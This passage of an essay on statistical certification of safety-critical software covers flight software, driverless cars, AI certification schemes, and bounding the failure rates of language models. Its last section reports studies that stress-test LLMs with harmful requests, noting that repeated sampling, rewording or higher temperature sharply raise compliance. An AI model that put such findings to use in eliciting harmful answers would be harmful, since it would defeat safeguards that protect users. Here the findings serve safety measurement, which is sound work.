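so a test without failures needs n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²). Because δ is squared, a bound ten times stricter needs a hundred times as many trials. At 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the failure-free test needs about 4.6 × 10⁹ trials and Hoeffding's inequality about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million trials per second, the first would take 77 minutes and the second 73,000 years.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it holds for any measurement between 0 and 1, including measurements that vary far more than a rare failure does. That generality is useful when each trial produces a graded score. For pass-or-fail results, the exact method needs the same assumptions and always gives a tighter bound. For the specimen test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 12.6 failures per 1,000 scans, compared with 0.92 from the exact method.

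### Ultra-high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software against a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this bound fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow, they would wait 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. A reliable estimate would require far more than one failure.

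Predicting reliability from the failures that developers find while debugging can still require many thousands of years of testing. A reliability growth model fits a trend to these failures as the developers remove bugs, and extrapolates it to the finished program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging, and in the fitted trend it fell by a factor of about four with each bug removed. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years at the program's normal speed of ten inputs per second. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

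Littlewood explains that debugging slows down badly because frequent bugs show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In a large set of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Even for modest bounds, he also objects that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault. The cautious course is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only its failure-free running since the repair. This rule would be very expensive for an AI developer who updates a model every few weeks, because each update would restart the count.

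Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. If someone with no strong prior opinion sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, they should give it a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. The chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the risk of failure in the next hour is about 1/t₀. Reducing that risk to one in a billion requires about a billion hours of observation without a failure.

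Backing up a program with a second, separately written version helps less than one might hope, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for any program. Littlewood cites experiments in which such versions failed together more often than chance would explain. A more promising design pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that engineers might get it completely right, like the hard-wired system that backs up Sizewell's 100,000 lines of code. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw, the pair fails at most once in a million demands, provided those two events are independent. Testers can check the main system's failure rate, but the chance of a flaw in the backup is a judgement.

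Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested against their requirement in 16 days. Developers can also speed up testing for many AI systems by running thousands of copies at once. The chatbot in the previous section, with a billion queries a day and a bound of one in a billion, would accumulate the required 4.6 billion trials in under five days.

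But someone has to judge the answers. At ten seconds per answer, judging 4.6 billion answers would take about 6,400 people a full year. An automated judge would be faster, but if it missed even a small share of the failures, the test could pass a chatbot that violated its bound. Methods that steer the tests towards rare failures need fewer trials but more assumptions.

### Driverless miles

American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. The answer is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability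 of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that it takes about 5 billion miles to show that the cars' fatality rate is 20% lower than human drivers' when some deaths occur during testing.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. By the exact method, three crashes in 271 million miles give an upper limit on the crash rate of one per 35 million miles, compared with a rate of one per 4.7 million for human drivers. If the human benchmark is sound, this is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes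 than human drivers.

The same mileage is barely enough to draw any conclusion about deaths. Waymo's comparison groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury. If none of the three crashes in that group was fatal, the company would still be 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If one was, it would need about 435 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million miles up to March, which suggests the fleet now adds roughly 50 million miles every three months. At that rate, it could reach 435 million within a year, but 5 billion would take more than twenty years.

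These calculations treat every mile as a draw from one operating domain, which is narrower than driving in general. The cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz points out, while the RAND benchmark covers all American roads. Averages across cities also hide differences. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

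The software also changed as the miles accumulated. Littlewood's strict rule would count only the miles since the last update, so no company would ever reach 275 million. Zhao and colleagues modelled the trend in reliability instead. They fitted eight reliability growth models to data from 51 months of Waymo's earlier tests, in which a human driver took over from the software 528 times. The models' predictions differed, and most were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic until the researchers corrected them using their past errors. The corrected models put the median distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but the models cannot show that the latest update has made the car worse until the car fails again.

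### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot support a strict bound, the assessor has to draw on what she knew before the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every range of failure rates. Few people can justify one, and when the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor has made up. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, does not require a complete prior.

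The assessor first states an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the bound δ, and her confidence θ that the developers have met it. In the paper's example, δ is the rate of deaths per mile for human drivers, and ε is a hundredth of that, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. She might base her confidence on a simple emergency-braking system that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

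Infinitely many priors fit that one statement. The method searches them all for the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. When no failures occur, the worst prior turns out to have only two possibilities. With probability θ, the cars only just meet the goal, and with probability 1 − θ, they are only just worse than the bound. Bayes' theorem then gives her confidence after n clean miles:

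confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the confidence she wants, c, and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (δ − ε).

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars meet the goal has odds of 9 to 1, and she needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. The test only has to roughly double her odds, which takes 69 million clean miles instead of the 275 million that the classical calculation requires. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. The same formula works for modest bounds. If a hospital's assessor is 90% sure that the X-ray program misses no more than 1 collapsed lung per 10,000 scans, about 830 clean scans will make her 95% sure that it misses fewer than 1 per 1,000.

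The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the prior, which requires the assessor to be 90% sure, before any car goes on the road, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. No amount of incident-free driving will support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

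Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical figure with one death is 435 million. The increase is so large because of what the worst prior assumes. Zhao and colleagues assume that even perfect software would leave a risk of at least 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, from burst tyres for example, and under the worst prior, cars that meet the goal are about that safe. A death in such cars would be almost impossible, so a single one is strong evidence for the other possibility, that the cars are worse than people.

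The most conservative prior for one question may not be the most conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst prior changes when an assessor wants the probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly, instead of a limit on its failure rate. A certificate that calls its calculation conservative therefore has to state which claim it is conservative about.

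### When clean tests lower confidence

All the formulas so far assume that trials are independent. Successive miles on the same road in the same weather are not independent, and a car that has just misread a junction may well misread the next one. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who doubts independence, and find that a long enough run of tests without failure can reduce her confidence.

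In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. She also allows a 5% chance that successive test results are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the correlation is total, so a system that is too unreliable will pass every test under the test conditions if it passes the first. Her confidence that the system meets the bound is then about 90% after 40,000 tests without a failure, but it falls to 43% after 300,000 and below 0.1% after a million.

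Even a good system should fail eventually. If it fails on average once in 100,000 demands, the chance of a million clean tests in a row is less than one in 20,000. A flaw in the test is a much better explanation for such a run. Perhaps the test cases were too easy, or the people checking the answers missed the failures.

A few isolated failures would reassure her, since they show that the test can detect failures and that one result does not determine all the others. Her confidence can then approach certainty as she sees more tests without failures. If the system might be entirely free of faults, her confidence levels off instead of collapsing. Salako and Zhao consider freedom from faults plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a driverless car.

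The numbers in this example come from the most sceptical position that the assessor's beliefs permit, and few real assessors would be that sceptical. But she should still find evidence that the trials are independent before paying for a long test. Drawing scans at random from a year's records, as in the specimen test, deals with most of the problem, but it does not help if the radiologists who check the answers miss the same faint collapses as the program.

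### Recording the type of failure

Company logs often record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much this missing detail matters. Their example is a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). They compare an assessor who knows only the total number of failures with one who knows the number of each type.

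If the monitor never fails, an assessor who ignores the type of error needs the same number of trials as one who takes it into account. After one failure, the numbers can differ greatly. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions in a row and then gets one wrong. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor who ignores the type needs around 10 billion further decisions without a failure. The assessor who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion if she assumes that neither type of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. If she cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of error, no amount of further evidence is enough, because under the worst-case prior a good monitor could not have made the error she saw, so this monitor must be a bad one.

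An assessor with a coarse log may therefore think she is being cautious when she is not. For logs that cannot be improved, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible split of the failures between the types and using the worst. This is safe but burdensome, and it would be easier for a certificate to require that the log record the type from the start.

However, the amount of evidence needed after a failure depends on how assessors sort failures into types. They can always divide failures more finely, for example into dangerous manoeuvres missed by day and by night, and each division creates a new type that a good monitor might never have shown. The authority should therefore name the types in advance, as with groups of patients.

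### What the remaining doubt costs

Even a well-supported certificate leaves some probability that the system does not meet its bound, and this can matter more than the bound itself. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to a workshop on dependable computing, gives an example about new airliner models. Suppose that 90% of properly certified models have an accident risk of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a newly certified model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of up to

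0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the models that should not have passed. Making the good models ten times safer would not noticeably change the passenger's risk, while halving the share of bad ones would halve it. For the same reason, a bound of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence is of little use for estimating the total risk without an estimate of the risk in the other 5% of cases.

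If the new model completes 1,000 flights without an accident, it is very unlikely to be one of the bad ones, and the passenger's risk falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This figure assumes we know that bad models crash once in 100 flights. If we don't know their crash rate, the risk after 1,000 safe flights could still be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, because a model that crashes once in 1,000 flights could easily complete that many without an accident. Passengers on the early flights are also exposed to the higher risk while this evidence is being gathered.

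Strigini suggests reducing that early risk with a "backup claim", a weaker bound that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If engineers can show that even a bad model has an accident at most once in 10,000 flights, the first passenger's risk falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Regulators already like to see such material in safety cases, although they wouldn't need it if they fully believed the main claim.

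## Two certification schemes based on statistical tests

If testers record only whether each trial failed, a thousand trials without a failure support a bound on the failure rate no stricter than about 3 in 1,000. Levy and Perl want to certify much lower failure rates without running billions of trials, so they use a method that also measures how close each trial came to failing. TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian inspection and certification company, already sells a certificate for AI systems based on plain counts of right and wrong answers.

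### Levy and Perl's framework

Besides δ, the authority must specify the disturbances the system has to withstand, such as sensor noise or a change of phrasing. Levy and Perl use these to define the operating domain. The testers feed disturbed inputs to the system and look only at its outputs. The developer can therefore keep its code and weights secret, and a regulator without machine-learning specialists could commission the test. Anyone who repeats the test against the same δ can confirm or refute the certificate. However, the outputs must include confidence scores, which not every product shows.

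Two programs do the measuring. RoMA is the robustness test for a single input, and gRoMA averages its estimates over many inputs. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, had in mind disturbances that arise in normal operation, such as scratches on a camera lens or a faulty data link, and left out deliberate attacks. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Take one image and make 1,000 copies, each with small random changes to its pixels.
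2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any label other than the one it gave the original. The copy counts as a failure if this score is above a threshold, such as 60%.
3. Check whether the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Anderson-Darling test, which pays particular attention to extreme values, serves for this.
4. If they do not, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ and chooses λ to bring the scores closer to a bell curve. Then test again, and stop without a result if the scores still do not fit.
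5. From the mean and standard deviation, calculate how much of the curve lies above the threshold.

(Levy and Katz call the threshold δ, the letter that Levy and Perl also use for the safety bound.)

For one image, the scores had a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The threshold of 60% was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of random disturbances would cause a failure. For another image, the scores fitted a bell curve only after the transformation. The threshold was then 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, so about one in 10,000 disturbances would cause a failure.

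The threshold means that a wrong verdict with 55% confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is that low. Excluding these errors is fair only if the product gives the warning.

Levy and Katz ran the method on 10,000 small pictures in 37 minutes. Fewer than 13% of the pictures produced normally distributed scores without the transformation, and about 10% produced no result even with it. In another experiment, 18% produced no result. Levy and Katz suggest using larger samples or other inputs in such cases, but a tester who replaces the inputs that produced no result no longer has a random sample. If those inputs are also the fragile ones, the average over the rest will overstate the system's robustness.

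### Six standard deviations

For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the threshold must be six standard deviations above the mean, but the most extreme of 1,000 scores is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations away. Anything beyond that is extrapolation, which assumes the same normal distribution holds where there are no data.

The normality test can only detect departures from a bell curve that show up in the sample, so it does not guarantee that the result is sound, although Levy and Katz think it does. Suppose that one disturbance in 10,000 hits a small region where the network is wrong with high confidence, and that all other scores follow a bell curve with the threshold six standard deviations out. A sample of 1,000 will miss that region nine times in ten. RoMA will then give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl concede that a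 narrow, catastrophic weakness of this kind could lead to an unsafe system being certified, and they consider such weaknesses common in very large networks.

Sampling error matters too, though much less. Even if the scores were normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 1,000 of them would typically be off by about 2%. At six standard deviations, an error of that size can more than double the calculated failure probability.

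### Checks against exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that computes the true failure rate by dividing the whole input space into safe and unsafe regions. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimate was within one percentage point of the true rate on all six. Levy and Perl conclude that statistical testing can be accurate enough for safety-critical uses.

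The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the six networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. At such rates, counting the failures among 1,000 random inputs would usually also give an estimate within one or two percentage points of the true rate. An error of one percentage point is also ten million times 10⁻⁹. RoMA underestimated the failure rates of four of the six networks, in one case giving 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%.

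Levy and Perl also describe the comparison as if it had covered networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Levy and colleagues tried five of these networks, but Exact Count ran out of time on all of them. RoMA estimated failure rates of 0.8 to 2.8% for the five, but the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

The same researchers tried RoMA on text, using two versions of a 110-million-parameter language model that labels sentences as positive or negative, a far simpler task than a chatbot's. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, though RoMA's estimates were still close. It estimated that the two versions labelled 94.44% and 93.94% of misspelt sentences correctly, and testing every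 possible one-letter error gave 94.61% and 93.84%. But a failure rate of 6% depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, so these results are little evidence that RoMA is accurate in the tail.

Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot support a certificate when the scores are not normally distributed, and they suggest two alternatives. Testers can try every input in a small domain, as in the experiment with typing errors, though for most systems this would take far too long. Otherwise, the authority can narrow the domain until the scores become normal and declare the rest uncertified. Levy and Perl's example is to test synonym substitutions instead of typing errors. The authority would then be choosing the domain to suit the test, and a certificate that covers only synonyms would not help users, who will still make typing errors.

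### From one input to a whole system

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) draws random inputs from one category, discards those that the network gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. The test network mislabelled about 6.3% of images, but its gRoMA scores were between 99.52% and 99.91%, depending on the category. The failures that gRoMA found would add less than half a percentage point to the 6.3%, even if all of them were additional mistakes, so the score omits most of the network's errors.

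An X-ray program that misses one collapsed lung in three could do very well on this test. The testers would discard the scans it got wrong, and would check only whether it still found the other collapses after they added some noise. The obvious repair is to add the ordinary errors back in:

P(failure) ≤ P(wrong without disturbance) + P(right without disturbance) × P(disturbance changes the verdict).

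However, RoMA cannot estimate the first term, because it treats the network's output on the original input as correct. Testers have to measure that term by comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers on new inputs, and for a bound of 10⁻⁹ this requires the three billion trials that RoMA was meant to avoid.

The average also depends on which inputs the testers drew. To account for this, Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the full range of values a score can take, here 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images per category, the chance that the average is too high by more than 0.05 could be as large as 61%. They instead assume that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their mean, which lowers this upper limit to less than 0.16% for every category.

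The narrower range rests on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed, which is implausible for scores clustered near 100%. In the original RoMA experiment, the scores for aeroplanes averaged 99.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put more than 40% of the images above 100%. In any case, a margin of five points only limits the failure rate to about 5%, which is 50 million times as high as 10⁻⁹.

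### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a camera system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians. They tested no such system and report no data, although they write that the example validates the method under industrially realistic conditions. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each has a weight w for how often the car meets it, and the system passes if

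w₁P(failure | glare) + w₂P(failure | scratches) + w₃P(failure | noise) ≤ δ.

A risk budget like this is sensible because it makes the developer state how common each condition is, and a failed test shows which condition needs work. But RoMA gives a probability per image, while δ is a probability per hour, and Levy and Perl do not convert one into the other. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000 images. A network that fails on one image in a billion would therefore fail about once every 9,300 hours, roughly 100,000 times as often as the bound allows.

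Multiplying by 108,000 would not be right either. Missing a pedestrian in one image hardly matters if the system finds her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. But low sun can blind the camera for several seconds, so misses tend to come in long runs. The certificate would have to define how many consecutive misses count as a failure, and someone would have to measure how often such runs occur. Testing each disturbance separately also leaves out combinations, such as low sun on a scratched lens. And because gRoMA would use only images in which the network had correctly detected a pedestrian, a car that often braked with nothing in its way could still pass.

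### Levy and Perl's replies

Levy and Perl acknowledge many of their method's limits, including its dependence on normally distributed scores, the risk that the authority defines the wrong domain, and the fact that industry has not yet adopted the tools. In their view, these limits define where the framework applies and do not undermine it. They ask for a public guide to which kinds of system and disturbance produce normally distributed scores, and for research into methods that assume no particular distribution.

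The guide would help with failure rates of a few per cent. A method without distributional assumptions would be more trustworthy, but it would still need the sample sizes in the previous section. Levy and Perl also worry that Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious that safe systems will fail the test. That caution does not correct for a tail estimate that is too optimistic, because gRoMA puts RoMA's estimates into the inequality as if they were exact.

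The two-stage structure is worth keeping, and it doesn't need RoMA. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, testers could draw a few thousand random inputs, compare the system's answers with the truth, and apply the exact binomial method. Like RoMA, this needs no access to the weights, and it also counts ordinary errors. RoMA would still be useful for comparing versions of a network or finding the categories where noise causes the most errors. In Levy and Katz's experiment, noise made the network fail on cats more than four times as often as on trucks.

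### The TÜV AUSTRIA scheme

TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI certificate uses random sampling of this simpler kind. The company has developed the scheme with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019, and its auditors have assessed several AI systems already in commercial use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes it as the only certificate then on the market that covered the quality of the finished AI product as well as the development process. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the current version, in which auditors examine software security, ethics and data protection, but the core is a statistical test of whether the system does its job.

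The developer must first define the operating domain in three parts: the intended use and conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and a recipe for drawing random samples. The recipe affects what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers draw parts at random, a system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80%. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, a system that scores 80% must be right about at least 60% of the red parts.

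The EU's AI Act requires representative test data but does not define "representative" for the complex datasets that machine learning uses. Schweighofer and colleagues propose calling a sample representative if the testers drew it independently and at random, following the recipe. They adopt the reading of an "average informed user", modelled on the average consumer in product liability law, because people may interpret the written recipe differently.

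This gives auditors a way to settle disputes, but two informed users can still disagree about details that decide the result. The specimen X-ray certificate covers general hospitals in one country. Suppose the program misses 0.5 collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans in large hospitals and 3 per 1,000 in small ones, and that half of the hospitals are small but take only a tenth of the scans. Testers who draw scans at random from the whole country should find about 0.75 misses per 1,000, which is within the bound of 1. Testers who pick a hospital at random and then a scan from it should find about 1.75. Both could reasonably say they had sampled the country's general hospitals, so the recipe has to specify exactly how to draw the scans.

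The developer also sets minimum performance requirements, such as a correct decision in at least 99% of cases, based on its business needs and legal duties, and adjusts them after a risk analysis. The required confidence of the test depends on how much remaining risk the developer is willing to bear. Levy and Perl would not let the company that wants to sell the product make either decision.

Auditors use the same calculation as for the specimen certificate to decide whether the system passes. At 95% confidence, a system that must be right 90% of the time does not pass with 94 correct answers out of 100 but does pass with 188 out of 200, although both are 94%.

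### Many tests at once

A system usually has to meet several requirements, and each test adds another chance of a wrong pass. A system that fell just short of 20 requirements would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests at 95% confidence. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore limit the chance of any wrong pass across the whole set. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each may wrongly pass a system only 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, this raises the number of failure-free trials needed from roughly 3,000 to 6,000.

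Correcting for multiple tests is stricter than necessary if the system must pass every test to get its certificate. A system that violates one requirement is then certified only if it wrongly passes the test for that requirement, which has at most a 5% chance of happening however many other tests it takes. The correction is needed when the certificate presents each requirement as a separate finding that customers may rely on.

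Repeated attempts also require a correction. A developer who submits ten versions that all narrowly miss the safety bound, each tested on a fresh sample, has a 40% chance of getting at least one certified. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among successive versions in advance.

### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits but do not say how often each occurred. Some developers tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended to sell it across Europe. Others had test sets too small to support a conclusion, or ran no statistical test at all. Some examined individual failures, found a systematic weakness, and ignored it because the overall score was good enough.

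Another mistake was to simulate difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting pictures taken in those conditions. This is also a problem for Levy and Perl, whose braking example relies on simulated glare and scratches. A network may handle artificial scratches well but real ones badly, and RoMA would not detect the difference.

Many of the mistakes involve data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development. Auditors found that some developers had put frames from one video in both the training and test data, and that some had adjusted their data using statistics from the whole set before splitting it. Schweighofer and colleagues also cite a well-known pneumonia detector from 2017. Its developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, so scans of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data. The model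 learned to recognise patients, and its performance fell when the developers split the data by patient instead. The specimen certificate assumes that the developer never saw the test scans. This error can occur even if that is true, so the certificate should say "patients" instead of "scans".

Auditors cannot detect leakage from a test score. This is one reason Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle the quality of an AI system. Their auditors also review how the developer collected the data, built the model and plans to monitor it. Much of this review would be less important if the certification body collected its own test data after the developer had finished the model, though collecting enough data on rare events like a collapsed lung could take a long time.

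### The schemes compared

| | Levy and Perl's framework, using RoMA | TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | Random disturbances rarely change a correct verdict | The system meets each performance requirement on random inputs from its domain |
| Who sets the bound | A public authority | The developer, after a risk analysis |
| What testers need | Confidence scores and a realistic model of the disturbances | Fresh random inputs with known answers, and the development records |
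| Riskiest assumption | The bell curve continues far beyond the data | The sample resembles later use |
| What it leaves out | Ordinary errors, attacks, fairness, inputs outside the domain | A public limit on risk, and models without a specific use |
| Status | A proposal | On sale, but not accredited |

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors cover several things that Levy and Perl exclude. They require developers to try current attack methods on the model, to set limits on unfairness in advance, and to show that the system can recognise inputs it was not built for. But outsiders cannot easily check the auditors' work. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the full list of requirements is not public, so other auditors cannot apply it. TÜV AUSTRIA also sells preparation for certification under its own scheme, which gives it a stake in the success of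 some systems it may later judge.

A regulator could combine the better parts of the two schemes. It would publish δ and the sampling procedure for each type of product, as Levy and Perl want, and have auditors test the system on random inputs with known answers, as TÜV AUSTRIA does. For the X-ray program, this would take a few thousand scans and three radiologists to read them. This testing would not work for the braking system at 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a figure that low would require a different kind of evidence.

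## Probability bounds for language models and agents

The exact binomial method works for any system whose trials testers can draw at random and mark right or wrong. Testers can do both with a program that reads X-rays, which also gives the same answer whenever it reads the same scan. A language model accepts any text, so nobody has a full list of inputs to draw from. It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on another. Deciding whether an answer is dangerous often takes judgement. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a file system or an email program, each step also depends on the earlier ones.

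A certificate for a language model or agent can bound the probability that one fixed prompt produces a failure, that a random prompt from a stated population does, or that a whole task goes wrong. These probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same model, so the certificate must specify which one it bounds.

### One prompt, many answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 1% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 27% of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

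Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and give each harmful answer the weight

P(answer, real model) / P(answer, unsafe version).

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the real model's failure probability. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the real model gives each of them a thousand times less often. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers with a weight of 1/1,000 each, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

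The result is an estimate, not a bound. If the real model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, 500 samples may not include it, and the estimate will be too low. Mixing some of the real model into the unsafe version at every token (a word or part of a word) caps the weights, but for an answer of 100 tokens and an equal mix, the cap is 2¹⁰⁰, which is far too high to give a useful guarantee. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which are too few to confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

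Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a bound that needs no confidence level, but it is only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a known probability on each branch. Their algorithm explores the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability cannot be below this sum, because unexplored branches can only add to it. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the highest lower bound was 1.3 in a million, for Llama 3.2 3B answering a question about robbing a bank.

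A lower bound on the probability of harm can refute a certificate but cannot support one. A lower bound of 1.3 in a million rules out an upper bound of 1 in a billion for that prompt, but is compatible with one of 1 in 10,000. Whether a model can be certified therefore depends on δ, and Nazeri and colleagues go too far when they write that the harmful answers they found show that the model cannot be. To get an upper bound of δ from the same tree, they would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. Only finished answers would count, because an answer that starts harmlessly can still turn harmful, and there are far too many finished answers to add up.

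The exact binomial method gave upper limits between 3.8% and 28%. These limits are loose mainly because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 95 complete answers. With 30,000 answers to one prompt, all harmless, the same method would support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

However, a bound for one prompt is of little use if users can phrase the request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. A certificate also has to fix the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the lower bound about a trillionfold.

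### A population of prompts

To bound a failure rate across prompts, testers need to sample prompts from a population, not just collect many answers to a few prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly samples answers to about 90 safety prompts and treats each answer as an independent trial, which he acknowledges is only an approximation. If 1% of all prompts were of a dangerous type, a random set of 90 would contain none of them 40% of the time. In that case, even a million answers to those 90 prompts would not reveal the problem.

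School maths problems provide a cleaner population. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned word problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Every version had a known answer, so grading needed no judge. In the main comparison, a model failed if a majority vote over its 16 attempts did not give the correct answer. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 2.5 times in 10,000 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 6.1 times, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not show.

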